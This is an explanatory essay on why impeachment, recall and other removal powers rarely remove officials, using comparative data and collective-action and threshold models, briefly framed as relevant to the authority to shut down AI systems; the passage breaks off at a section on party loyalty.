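# Why impeachment, recall and other removal powers are rarely used, and what that suggests about AI shutdown authority

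## Removal powers and how often they are used

A removal power is a legal power to end an official's tenure before the term expires. Impeachment is the best known. Others let voters recall an official, a parliament withdraw its confidence from a government, or colleagues declare a leader unfit to serve. As of 2017, 90% of presidential and semi-presidential systems (those with a fixed-term president, alone or beside a prime minister) had constitutional rules for removing the president. Legislators often propose impeachment and voters start hundreds of recall efforts a year, but few of these end with anyone leaving office, and no US president has lost office through impeachment.

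The gap between attempts and removals is also relevant to shutdown authority, the legal or organisational power to order an AI system suspended, restricted, withdrawn or switched off. As with a removal power, somebody has to start the process, others usually have to agree, and those involved may face repercussions for acting. Shutdown authority is newer and has only a short record so far, while removal from political office has a long one, much of which scholars have counted.

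### The main removal powers

Impeachment is a formal accusation by a legislature that opens a removal process. English parliaments were using it against the king's ministers by 1386, and the drafters of the US Constitution borrowed it in 1787. The House of Representatives impeaches an official when a majority agrees to a resolution of charges, called "articles of impeachment", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impeachment Process in the House of Representatives* (2024). The Senate then tries the case, and the official is removed only if two-thirds of the senators present vote to convict. The grounds are treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". The Congressional Research Service's *Impeachment and the Constitution* (2023) interprets the Constitution as leaving the House to decide whether to impeach on these grounds.

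Other countries differ in who decides on removal and on what grounds. In South Korea, the legislature impeaches and the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove the president. Of the 149 constitutions that allowed for removing a head of state in 2017, 88 listed crimes as a ground and 69 listed violations of the constitution. Twenty allowed removal for something close to general dissatisfaction. Paraguay's, for example, permits impeachment for bad performance in office.

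In a parliamentary system, a majority of the legislature can bring down a prime minister's government for any reason through a no-confidence vote, without a charge of wrongdoing. Britain's Parliament last used impeachment in 1806, and it had little need for the procedure once ministers had to resign when they lost its confidence. Counts of impeachment leave out no-confidence votes. *Impeachment in Comparative Perspective* (2024), for example, covers presidents and excludes prime ministers because parliaments discipline them through confidence votes instead. The figures below therefore describe officials with fixed terms, who are harder to remove by design.

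A recall is a public vote, usually forced by a petition, on whether an official stays in office. According to Ballotpedia's entry *Recall (political)*, 39 US states allow recall of local officials, and 19 of those also allow it for state officials. Twelve of the 39 require petitioners to give legal or political grounds, while the rest allow recall for any reason. A few countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador, also allow recall of the president.

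A declaration of incapacity is meant for a leader who cannot do the job, for example because of illness. Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare in writing that the president is unable to carry out the duties of the office. The vice president then takes over the president's powers, though the president is only suspended, not removed. If the president objects, Congress has three weeks to decide, and the president resumes power unless two-thirds of each house sides with the vice president.

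Elsewhere, legislators have used incapacity clauses for openly political purposes. In 1997, opponents of Ecuador's president Abdalá Bucaram lacked the two-thirds of Congress needed to impeach him, so they voted 44 to 34 to remove him for mental incapacity, which required only a majority. Bucaram was erratic, but hardly incapacitated in any medical sense.

### Removal as a chain of steps

These powers differ, but in each one someone starts the process, someone may investigate, one or more bodies agree to the removal, and a successor takes over.

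| Power | Who starts | Who investigates | Who must agree | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impeachment of a US president | A member of the House | Usually the House Judiciary Committee | A House majority, then two-thirds of senators present | The vice president, for the rest of the term |
| Impeachment of a South Korean president | A majority of the National Assembly | The National Assembly | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then the Constitutional Court | The prime minister, until an election within 60 days |
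| Recall of a US local official | Petition organisers | Election officials, who check the signatures | Enough signers, then a majority of voters | Depends on local rules |
| No-confidence vote | Members of parliament | Nobody need do so | Usually a majority in parliament | A new prime minister, or whoever wins a new election |
| Twenty-Fifth Amendment | The vice president and a cabinet majority | Nobody need do so | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress, if the president objects | The vice president |

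Impeachment can lead to removal very quickly. Paraguay's lower house impeached President Fernando Lugo on 21 June 2012 by 76 votes to 1, and the Senate removed him the next day by 39 to 4. Impeachment can also fail at the last step. South Korea's Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun in 2004, but the Constitutional Court reinstated him, ruling that only a grave violation of law could justify removal.

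The people deciding on a removal know who comes next. Of the 69 presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that address succession after a removal, 51 call for a new election and the rest let a vice president or other official finish the term. American recall rules vary. In 2025, the council president automatically became interim mayor of Cleveland Heights, Ohio, after the mayor was recalled, while San Francisco's mayor appointed someone to a recalled supervisor's seat (Ballotpedia, 2026). In Mesa, Arizona, a challenger won the seat in the recall election itself. The Cleveland Heights mayor had argued against his own recall because it would hand too much power to the council president. States also revise these rules, as California voters did in November 2026 (LAist, *California voters overhaul recall elections, pass Democratic-backed Prop 5*, 2026).

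Removing an official occasionally takes another step after the decision, because somebody has to carry it out. Voters in Avenal, California, recalled their mayor and three council members in April 2026, but the city council rejected the certified results. The recall's organisers went to court to challenge the officials' right to stay in office, according to Ballotpedia (2026).

A chain of this kind has a simple arithmetic. The chance of removal is the product of the chances at each step, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

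P(removal) = P(someone starts) × P(serious inquiry, given a start) × P(first body agrees, given an inquiry) × P(second body agrees, given the first)

Suppose those chances are 50%, 40%, 50% and 30%. Their product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%, and doubling any one of them only raises it to 6%. Removal can therefore be rare even when no single step is impossible. An explanation that focuses on one step, such as the Senate's two-thirds rule, may be right about that step and still account for only part of the result.

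The qualification "given that the earlier steps have succeeded" matters because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if one presidency in ten has a scandal so grave that each of four steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, and each step has a 20% chance in the other nine, then the average chance for each step is 26%. Multiplying the four averages gives a removal chance of less than 0.5%. The correct figure is 4.2%, about nine times as high, because nearly all the removals come from the presidencies with grave scandals.

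A legislator who expects the Senate to acquit may also see no point in starting an impeachment, so a low chance of conviction makes impeachment itself less likely. The Texas Democrat Al Green disputes this reasoning. In *Impeaching President Donald J. Trump for high crimes and misdemeanors*, a resolution over the war with Iran, Green (2026) insists that the House may impeach without any evidence that two-thirds of the Senate would convict, which is legally correct. The resolution went to the Judiciary Committee in December 2026. An earlier one had died in September, when Republicans moved to table it, a motion that disposes of a resolution without a vote on its merits (CBS News, *House kills Rep. Al Green's resolution to impeach Trump*, 2026). Some Democrats helped to stop it, and Solender (2026), in *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help*, reported that some of them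 privately called the vote a distraction.

### Presidents around the world

Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state, aimed at 128 people. Parliaments passed 22 impeachment votes, and ten presidents lost office through impeachment.

| Stage or outcome | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2018 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some deputies propose impeachment | 34 | 80 | 30 | 144 |
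| Deputies try and fail to get it on the agenda | 22 | 37 | 10 | 69 |
| Parliament votes and the motion fails | 3 | 11 | 6 | 20 |
| Parliament passes an impeachment vote | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| Head of state leaves before the process ends | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Removal through impeachment | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The first four rows follow a scale that the political scientist Young Hun Kim devised for *Impeachment and Presidential Politics in New Democracies* (2014). The lowest step is a "call", in which a party or group of legislators publicly commits to seeking impeachment. Rumours do not count, nor do calls from a single deputy or a party without seats. At step two, legislators take formal action, such as gathering colleagues' signatures or submitting a motion to a committee. Step three is a vote that fails, and step four is a vote that passes and authorises a trial. The resolution that the House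 tabled in September 2026 would presumably be at step two.

The rows cannot simply be added together. The number of proposals is the sum of the top two rows, 213, given cautiously as "at least 210" because it is often unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins. But the scale is supposed to list each attempt only under the highest step it reached. If that held strictly, the 42 attempts that came to a vote would be additional and the total would be 255. The bottom two rows are outcomes and overlap with the rows above them. Subtracting them from the 22 successful votes does not give the number of presidents who survived, because the row for early departures includes people like Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine, who fled in 2014 and whose parliament voted him out without passing formal articles of impeachment.

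The choice of total makes little difference, since ten removals are 4.7% of 213 proposals and 3.9% of 255. Of the 213, about one in five reached a vote in any chamber, roughly half of those passed, and a little under half of those that passed ended in removal. The proposals were also concentrated in a few countries. Ukraine had 25, Nigeria 17, South Korea 13, and Russia 13 in the 1990s alone. Together with Brazil, Ecuador and the Philippines, these countries account for close to half of the total.

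Impeachment proposals doubled from 56 in the 1990s to 117 in the 2000s, then fell to 40 over the next nine years, while removals barely changed. Ohnesorge's *Comparing Impeachment Regimes* describes impeachment as increasingly common around the world, which fits the earlier rise in proposals but not their later fall or the steady number of removals.

The ten who lost office were Fernando Collor (Brazil, 1992), Carlos Andrés Pérez (Venezuela, 1993), Albert Zafy (Madagascar, 1996), Alberto Fujimori (Peru, 2000), Joseph Estrada (Philippines, 2001), Abdurrahman Wahid (Indonesia, 2001), Rolandas Paksas (Lithuania, 2004), Fernando Lugo (Paraguay, 2012), Dilma Rousseff (Brazil, 2016) and Park Geun-hye (South Korea, 2017). Some of these cases are borderline. Collor resigned before the Senate convicted him, and Fujimori had already fled the country and tried to resign when Congress removed him.

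At least four more presidents now belong on the list. Peru's Congress removed Martín Vizcarra in November 2020, Pedro Castillo in December 2022 and Dina Boluarte in October 2025, each time by declaring the president to be in a state of "permanent moral incapacity". These removals should count if Fujimori's does, because Congress used the same clause against him. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol in April 2025, after the Assembly had impeached him for declaring martial law. Boluarte's successor, José Jerí, is harder to classify because Peru's Congress ousted him in February 2026 by censuring him as head of Congress, the post through which he had become interim president.

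Fourteen removals in 36 years is still very few, though the pace has been somewhat faster since 2018. Most of that increase comes from conflicts between president and Congress in Peru, so it is weak evidence of a worldwide trend.

Impeachment attempts are common in new presidential democracies. Kim found that from 1974 to 2003, about 45% of these countries faced at least one, as did nearly a quarter of their presidents. The sample covers only countries that became democracies from 1974 onwards, so it leaves out older ones such as Costa Rica. It also leaves out presidents who inherited the office without being elected to it, which would exclude Vizcarra and Boluarte, both former vice presidents. New democracies are probably more prone to impeachment attempts than old ones, so the 45% should not be generalized to all presidential systems. The coding looks sound. When Kim compared the cases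 with those in Aníbal Pérez-Liñán's earlier study of Latin America, the two studies differed on only two attempts in the countries that both covered.

### Federal officials in the United States

The American record is much longer, but no president has been removed through impeachment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives* has 22 entries since 1797, covering 21 people because the House impeached Trump twice.

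| Office | Impeachments | Convicted and removed | Resigned before a verdict | Acquitted | Charges dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Presidents | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Cabinet secretaries | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Senators | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

By the start of 2021, the House had impeached officials 20 times and the Senate had convicted eight of them. The House has since impeached Trump a second time, in January 2021, and Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, in February 2024. The Senate has not convicted anyone since 2010.

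Everyone the Senate has convicted was a judge. Eleven of the 15 impeached judges left office by conviction or resignation, while none of the seven other impeachments ended that way. Part of the reason must be that federal judges serve for life, and only impeachment can remove one who refuses to resign. Voters can replace a first-term president after four years, and a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. The charges also differ. Several of the convicted judges had taken bribes, lied under oath or evaded taxes, and it is easier to agree on whether someone did these things than on whether a president has abused power.

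Cabinet secretaries are subject to the same procedure, as ABC News' *Impeachment isn't only for presidents* (2026) explained when the question came up again in November 2026. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had introduced eight articles of impeachment against Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, mainly over the war in Iran. The House voted to block them, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans have been impeached?*. The total of 22 therefore excludes this attempt, as well as the effort to impeach Richard Nixon, who resigned in 1974 before the full House could vote.

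### Recall in American states and cities

Recall supplies far larger numbers, nearly all of them from local government. Shortly before the end of 2025 Ballotpedia had counted 388 officials targeted during the year and 44 removed. The final figures in Ballotpedia's annual analysis are slightly higher: 280 recall efforts, 395 officials targeted and 46 removed, or 12%. Another 22 officials resigned after an effort began. Fifteen faced the voters and survived. The efforts against 214 officials never reached the ballot, mostly for reasons to do with petitions, and at the end of the year 11 were waiting for a scheduled election and 91 were still the subject of a live campaign. (These add up to 399 because four people faced two efforts each.)

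The year was a poor one for recall campaigners, but not unusually so. From 2010 to 2025, an average of 358 officials a year faced a recall effort and 17% of them lost office, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan officials face highest number of recall efforts in Q1 2026* (2026). Campaigners did best in 2011, when 27% of targeted officials lost office, and worst in 2021, when the number of targets rose to 545 and voters removed 25.

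Campaigners tried to recall 329 officials in the first half of 2026, the highest midyear total since 2014. Nearly a third were in Michigan, and 58 were targeted for their part in data center projects. Thomas Ellis (2026) reports in Ballotpedia's recall newsletter that 8% of all the targeted officials lost office, compared with 79% of the 34 who faced a recall vote.

Only four governors have ever faced a recall vote, and two of them lost, most recently Gray Davis of California in 2003.

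### What to divide by

Both of Ellis's percentages are correct, but they apply at different stages of a recall. The 8% is relevant to someone deciding whether to start a petition, and the 79% to an official whose recall has just qualified for the ballot. The higher figure does not mean that voters will recall almost anyone, because campaigns that reach the ballot have already shown that they can find organisers and signatures.

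Unfinished cases also distort the success rate. The 12% figure for 2025 counts the 91 officials whose recall efforts were still running as having kept their jobs. Of the 297 efforts that had concluded, 46 had ended in removal, or about 15%. Similarly, the 2026 success rate was 4.1% in mid-April and had roughly doubled by the end of June, as more petitions reached elections.

The worldwide removal rate for presidents also depends heavily on the denominator. Ten removals amount to well under half of one percent of the country-years in which an impeachment could have happened, 8% of the 128 heads of state who faced a proposal, and 45% of the impeachment votes that passed. To judge whether a removal power works, we would need to know how often removal was warranted, and nobody has a list of those occasions. Proposals are a poor substitute because they include partisan gestures and miss every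 case in which legislators saw good grounds but kept quiet. Russia had 13 impeachment proposals in the 1990s but none between Vladimir Putin's rise to power and 2018, and few people would attribute that change to better presidential conduct.

So removals can be rare even when the power to remove works well. Most officials may behave tolerably, or the threat of removal may keep them in line or make them resign first. Nine heads of state left before the process against them was complete, almost as many as the ten whom impeachment removed. Weak cases may also be failing as they should, which fairly describes the South Korean court's decision in 2004. A completed removal, in turn, doesn't prove that the power worked well. Brazil's Senate removed Rousseff for an accounting manoeuvre that earlier presidents had also used.

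Better evidence of failure comes from cases where most of the political class wanted a leader gone and had no lawful way to act. In Honduras in 2009, the constitution gave Congress no power to impeach. Only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only after a criminal conviction. President Manuel Zelaya had lost the support of most of Congress and much of his own party over a plan to replace the constitution. One morning soldiers took him from his home and flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress declared the presidency vacant later that day. Most other governments called it a coup. Honduras added a legislative impeachment procedure to its constitution in 2013.

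## Why those who could remove an official wait for others to move

The Honduran legislators of 2009 had no lawful way to remove their president. More often the power exists and plenty of people want someone to use it, but they wait for each other. This may be a collective action problem, in which whoever goes first suffers for it while everyone shares the benefit. Or it may be a coordination problem, in which each person is willing to act alongside others but unsure that the others will. The two problems look the same from outside but have different remedies.

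### Leaving the cost to somebody else

The economist Mancur Olson set out the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a benefit reaches everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, each member has a reason to let others do the work. Olson argued that large groups therefore tend not to pursue their shared interests unless something compels members to contribute or rewards them individually for it.

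Suppose that 100 legislators would each gain 50 units of benefit from a president's removal. A legislator who joins the effort loses 2 units, perhaps in favours, and raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The legislator's own expected gain is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, which is less than the loss. The expected gain to all 100 together is 50 units, or 25 times the loss. No legislator therefore has a reason to join, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did.

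Reassuring legislators that a removal will succeed without them doesn't help with this problem, because it gives them even less reason to take on the burden of acting. Private rewards do help, so on Olson's account we should expect removals to start with people who have a personal stake, such as an ambitious rival or a politician whose own voters are demanding action. Small groups are also more likely to act, because one member may value the result enough to bear the whole burden alone.

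### Weingast's game

In a coordination problem, by contrast, reassurance is what people need. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the policing of rulers as a coordination problem. A ruler decides whether to violate the rights of two groups of citizens, A and B. Each group then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to challenge the ruler or stay quiet. The ruler falls only if both groups challenge.

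Some illustrative numbers show how this works. Each group has 10 units if the ruler respects its rights. A successful violation costs it 4, and challenging costs 1 whether or not the challenge succeeds. If the ruler violates the rights of both groups, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B stays quiet | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | 6, 6 | 6, 5 |
| A challenges | 5, 6 | 9, 9 |

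This game has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither group would gain by changing its choice alone. If both groups challenge, each gets 9, and a group that backed out alone would get 6. If both stay quiet, each gets 6, and a group that challenged alone would get 5. Both groups prefer the first outcome, but they can stay in the second indefinitely.

If p is the probability that B will challenge the ruler, A does better by challenging when 9p + 5(1 − p) is greater than 6, that is, when p is above 25%. Now suppose that the ruler punishes a lone challenger so severely that challenging alone yields 1 instead of 5. Challenging is then better for A only when p is above 62.5%. The ruler can therefore make joint action much less likely just by severely punishing people who act alone, even though the reward for acting together is still 9.

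The ruler's expectations matter too. Suppose the ruler gets 5 by respecting everyone's rights, 9 from a successful violation and 0 after losing office. A ruler who expects both groups to challenge a violation will respect their rights, so no challenge takes place. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because respecting them is in the ruler's interest.

The ruler has a better option, which is to violate the rights of only one group. If A is the only target, the payoffs become:

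| | B stays quiet | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | 6, 10 | 6, 9 |
| A challenges | 5, 10 | 9, 9 |

B now does better by staying quiet whatever A does. A can foresee this and stays quiet too, so in a single round the ruler gets away with it. B's reluctance is closer to Olson's problem than to a lack of assurance, because B would bear the burden of speaking up while A got the benefit.

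Repetition can change this. Suppose A will help B in the next round only if B helps A now. B loses 1 unit by helping today, but if B is the next target, A's help will reduce its loss from 4 to 1. B should therefore help if it thinks its chance of being next is more than one in three. Even with repetition, the bad outcome can persist, because neither group will help if it expects no help in return. Weingast argues that the groups need a shared understanding of what counts as a violation, which a constitution or a pact between elites can supply. His main historical case is England in the 1680s. James II ruled with the support of the Tories against the Whigs, then turned on the Tories too, and the two parties combined against him in 1688.

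Laboratory experiments give some support to this account and suggest that communication matters more than repetition. When individuals played a version of the game, repeated play alone was far from enough to stop leaders from dividing their subordinates. Communication reduced the problem substantially, and the crucial message came when the player the leader had not targeted announced an intention to resist. Cason and Mui repeated the experiment with small groups making each decision and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer. This gives mild support for applying the game to parties or cabinets, although participants in such experiments risk a little money rather than their careers.

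### Ten legislators

Weingast's game has two groups, but a legislature has many members, and some need many more people to act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much these differences can matter. A person's action threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of acting start to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on how much the person fears punishment as well as how strongly they want the result.

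If ten legislators have action thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with a threshold of 0 calls for the president's removal without waiting for anyone. The legislator with a threshold of 1 then joins, those two are enough for the next, and so on until all ten have called for removal. If the second legislator's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first still speaks out, but nobody follows because everyone else needs at least two others to go first.

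| Legislators already acting | Willing to act, original group | Willing to act, altered group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

The movement grows as long as more legislators are willing to act than are already acting. In the altered group it stalls in the second row, where one legislator is acting and only one is willing, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A journalist would probably report the first group as a party in revolt and the second as a lone dissenter among loyalists. Granovetter used a crowd of 100 potential rioters to show that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

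A group whose members are more willing to remove an official can be less likely to do so. Suppose all ten legislators have a threshold of 1, so that each would act if one colleague did. Their average threshold is far lower than in the original group, but nobody will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) make this point with a similar example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*.

They also found that stalled movements can restart by chance. In Granovetter's model, people always act when their threshold is reached and never before. Macy and Evtushenko gave people a small probability of acting too early or failing to act on time. At the lower of their two main noise settings, a member of our group who needs two others but sees only one would act about 12% of the time in each round, which is frequent enough to restart a movement. The effect was much stronger in large groups, however,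 so it would help a cabinet of 15 less than a crowd of thousands.

Legislators in the altered group can also break the deadlock more deliberately. Two of them now have a threshold of 2. If they privately agree to speak out together, each meets that threshold by joining the other and the first legislator, and all the rest then follow. This is presumably why rebels in real parties so often launch their campaigns with a joint letter.

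The model has limits when applied to legislatures. Granovetter did not test it empirically, and nobody can observe a legislator's threshold in advance. It fits the days of public statements before a formal vote better than the vote itself, when everyone decides at roughly the same time. In the model, people always become more willing to act as others join, whereas Olson's free riders become less willing once enough others have joined.

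Paraguay's removal of Fernando Lugo looks more like a cascade. A lower house of free riders would have left the work to the smallest sufficient number, but the vote to impeach was almost unanimous. Once a removal is certain to succeed, joining it costs almost nothing and staying out may be the riskier choice. (It is also possible that nearly all of them had simply wanted Lugo gone.)

### Why removals come as a surprise

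People usually can't see one another's thresholds, which makes the problem worse. The economist Timur Kuran explained why they can't in "Now Out of Never" (1991), an article about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Kuran distinguishes between what people want privately and what they say they want in public, and calls misrepresenting one's wishes under social pressure "preference falsification". Someone who dislikes the ruler weighs the discomfort of pretending against the penalty for speaking out. The penalty shrinks as open opposition grows, and at some point the person joins the opposition.

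Until then, this person looks just like a supporter. A leader whom most colleagues privately want to remove can therefore appear secure, and each of those colleagues, judging by what the others say, may believe they are nearly alone. If a small event then prompts a few of them to oppose the leader openly, many more can follow. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it.

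After a leader is removed, the same incentives push people the other way. Those who supported the leader in public now have good reason to say they were always opposed, and a removal that had looked impossible starts to look inevitable.

This means that counts of declared votes for removal are least reliable when colleagues most fear the leader. If five legislators say they would vote to convict, the true number may be five or fifty, and we can't use the theory to work out which. Some leaders look secure because their colleagues do support them, and it is too easy to find hidden opposition after every surprise and forget the many times none emerged. Kuran thought that such revolutions would keep surprising people for this reason.

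### A cabinet that the president can dismiss

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, which covers declaring a president incapacitated, relies on unusually vulnerable people to act first. It currently requires eight of the 15 department heads to join the vice president. The president cannot dismiss the vice president but chose the department heads and can dismiss any of them. Congress may by law name another body to replace the cabinet in this decision but has never done so, and nobody has ever invoked Section 4.

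Coordination is particularly difficult because the president can still fire department heads until the declaration reaches the leaders of Congress. Department heads must therefore find out in secret whether seven colleagues agree with them, and any of those colleagues could tell the president. The vice president must also agree, but stands to gain the president's powers, so moving first would look like a grab for power. It is safer for the vice president and the cabinet each to wait for the other. They must also expect to stay united, because they would have to repeat the declaration within four days if the president disputed it.

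As far as is known, the cabinet came closest to invoking the 25th Amendment in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, later told *USA Today* that she had discussed the amendment with colleagues and had offered Vice President Mike Pence whatever help he wanted. She resigned when Pence made clear that he would not invoke it. She seems to have needed few others to act with her, but Pence had to be one of them. Pence also objected to this use of the amendment, arguing in a letter to the Speaker of the House that it was meant for incapacity and that using it as a punishment would set a terrible precedent. If the rest of the cabinet agreed with him, their inaction was not a coordination problem.

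The power would be easier to use if the officials who act had some protection. Members of a separate body would have it if the president could not dismiss them. However, Congress can create such a body only by law, which means getting the president's signature or overriding a veto.

### Punishing the first to move

Legislators are usually safer than cabinet secretaries, but not everywhere. In Sri Lanka in 1991, dissidents in the governing United National Party joined the opposition in trying to impeach President Ranasinghe Premadasa. The constitution allowed a motion to proceed with the signatures of half the members of parliament if the Speaker thought the charges merited an inquiry. The organisers collected signatures in secret. This is a reasonable answer to the coordination problem, because nobody has to stand alone in public and each new signer can see who has already signed.

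Submitting the motion ended the secrecy. Premadasa suspended parliament, and his party expelled the leading dissidents. Under Sri Lankan law, members who lose their party membership can also lose their seats, and the dissidents lost theirs. The Supreme Court upheld the expulsions. Some of the signers withdrew their support, and the Speaker eventually rejected the motion for lack of valid signatures.

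Premadasa needed to punish only some of those who had signed. In Granovetter's terms, he removed the people with the lowest thresholds and raised the thresholds of those who remained. An American party cannot take away a member's seat like this, though it can support a rival in the next primary.

In 2017, South Africa's parliament voted by secret ballot on whether to remove President Jacob Zuma. Parliament elects the president and can remove one by a no-confidence vote, which needs the support of 201 of its 400 members. Zuma faced serious allegations of corruption and growing opposition within his own party, the African National Congress (ANC). An opposition party asked the Constitutional Court to require a secret ballot. In June, the court ruled that the Speaker could allow one, but left the decision to her. It recognised that members might need protection from intimidation, but also that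 secrecy could make it easier to bribe them. The Speaker announced the day before the vote that the ballot would be secret.

In a secret ballot on 8 August 2017, 177 members voted to remove Zuma, 198 voted to keep him and nine abstained. The opposition parties had 151 seats, so at least 26 ANC members must have voted against their own president. Earlier motions, decided by open vote, had failed largely along party lines. This looks like good evidence for Kuran's account, since members who had publicly supported Zuma voted differently when their votes were secret.

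However, some of the 26 might have defected even without a secret ballot. Since the previous open vote, Zuma had dismissed a respected finance minister, and newspapers had published a large cache of leaked emails about his business associates.

Even with a secret ballot, the motion to remove Zuma fell 24 votes short. A secret ballot protects defectors from punishment, but it also prevents them from encouraging one another. Members have to guess how many others will defect, whereas in an open vote or a series of public statements they can see who already has. Secrecy is therefore most useful when many members have already made up their minds and fear only the consequences, and less useful when they are waiting for others to act. Zuma left in February 2018, after Cyril Ramaphosa had won the party leadership and the ANC's executive had openly told Zuma to go.

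### Two votes in the House of Representatives

The models only partly explain why people waited in two recent votes in the United States. On 15 September 2026, the House tabled Al Green's resolution to impeach President Trump over killings by federal immigration officers. Solender and CBS News both report a vote of 232 to 147, with 47 members voting "present", a formal abstention.

The top three House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, were among those who had announced that they would vote "present". In a joint statement, they argued that impeachment should follow a full investigation, with documents, witnesses and public hearings, and that this work had not been done (The Express Tribune, *US House Democratic leaders say they will vote 'present' on Trump impeachment*, 2026). They also wanted to concentrate on the cost of living. Jeffries had given a more tactical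 reason the previous December, saying that Republicans would never let articles of impeachment reach the floor (Fox News, *Trump allies mock Democrats' criticism of Trump Iran strike*).

In KTRH's *64 House Democrats Help Republicans Kill Al Green's Trump Impeachment Effort* (2026), Green replies that the leaders admitted the president's conduct was impeachable and still wanted to wait, although "the Constitution doesn't have a wait clause in it". Green has a point, because the majority party controls House investigations, and Democrats had little chance of meeting the leaders' condition until they won a majority. In practice, the leaders were asking members to wait for the election.

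KTRH's figure of 64 presumably combines the 47 who voted "present" with 17 Democrats who voted to table. If so, and if all 64 had voted against tabling, the motion would still have passed by 215 to 211. The attempt was therefore hopeless with Democratic votes alone, but Democrats would have needed very few Republicans to defeat the motion.

Failure also does harm, according to Democrats who spoke anonymously in *Look for other ways to get attention* (Solender, 2026). One of them claimed, without offering evidence, that Trump's approval rating rises after each failed attempt. If so, an unsuccessful first move harms everyone on the same side, which gives colleagues a reason to discourage it that neither Olson nor Granovetter considered. Green compared himself to Rosa Parks, who did not expect to win when she refused to give up her seat on the bus.

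Green fits the role of the legislator with a threshold of 0. He had already forced votes on impeachment in 2017, 2018 and twice in 2025, so the main explanation can't be that he lost his primary in May and would not face another election. His following has grown since one of the 2025 votes, when 128 Democrats joined Republicans in tabling his resolution. By December of that year, the vote to table was 237 to 140 with 47 "present", according to The Lobby News' *H.Res. 939* (2025). The result in September 2026 was similar.

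Some of that following may be insincere. Solender found Democrats who privately disliked the effort but expected to support it because they feared their party's base. "If he forces it, I have no choice but to vote for it," said one, who had just accused Green of thinking only about himself. This is Kuran's preference falsification, but the usual pattern is reversed because public support for removal exceeds private support. We therefore cannot assume that private opinion always favours those trying to remove an official.

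On 10 November, a week after the midterm elections, the House voted 211 to 204 to refer Thomas Massie's articles of impeachment against Pete Hegseth to the Judiciary Committee, where they would expire with the current Congress. Republican leaders had proposed the referral. *GOP House rejects Hegseth impeachment effort* (Santaliz, 2026), ABC News' *Several Democrats missed the crucial Hegseth impeachment vote. Many blamed traffic* (2026) and the House Clerk's record, as reported in EconoTimes' *18 House Members Did Not Vote* (2026), all give this tally. The majority consisted of 210 Republicans and an independent. Massie and all 203 Democrats who voted opposed the referral.

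Eleven Democrats were absent. ABC News calculated that if they had all voted with their party, the motion would have failed by 215 to 211. But if the seven absent Republicans had also come and voted with their leaders, it would have passed by 218 to 215. Even if the motion had failed, the House would still have had to vote on the articles to impeach Hegseth.

Several of the absent Democrats blamed a traffic incident and a police escort that blocked their way to the Capitol. Nancy Pelosi was at a veterans' event in San Francisco, and Lou Correa had announced that he would miss the vote for a medical procedure. Members had at least 18 hours' notice of the vote time, and the leadership held the vote open for 29 minutes. Incoming Democrats bluntly criticized the absences. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, said, "You should show up and do your job," according to *Democrats face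 backlash for missing Hegseth impeachment vote* (King, 2026). The article gives the correct tally but wrongly reports that the motion to refer failed.

I think the absentees were more likely careless about a vote they expected to lose than free riders who chose to leave the effort to others. Olson would expect people to make less effort in their situation, since none of them could have changed the result alone. It would have taken seven more votes to tie the motion and so defeat it. But six of them reached the chamber in time for the next vote, which supports the story about traffic, and several said publicly that they favoured impeachment.

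Santaliz reports that Republican leaders had been bracing for a rebellion, and that before the election they had spared their members a vote by sending the House home early. In the end, only Massie dissented. Vice President JD Vance argued that Congress had many other ways to register policy disagreements, and many Republicans may have agreed with him. Others may have been ready to follow a second or third defector who never appeared. A single dissenting vote is consistent with both explanations, as in the example of the ten legislators.

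## Why parties protect their own leaders

Republicans may have been nearly united in the Hegseth vote partly because they were unsure what their colleagues would do, but party membership gives legislators other reasons to keep a leader in office. Members of the leader's party can lose from a removal even when it succeeds.

### When one party holds both branches

James Madison expected the branches of government to restrain one another because the people in each would defend its powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes disputed this expectation in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006).

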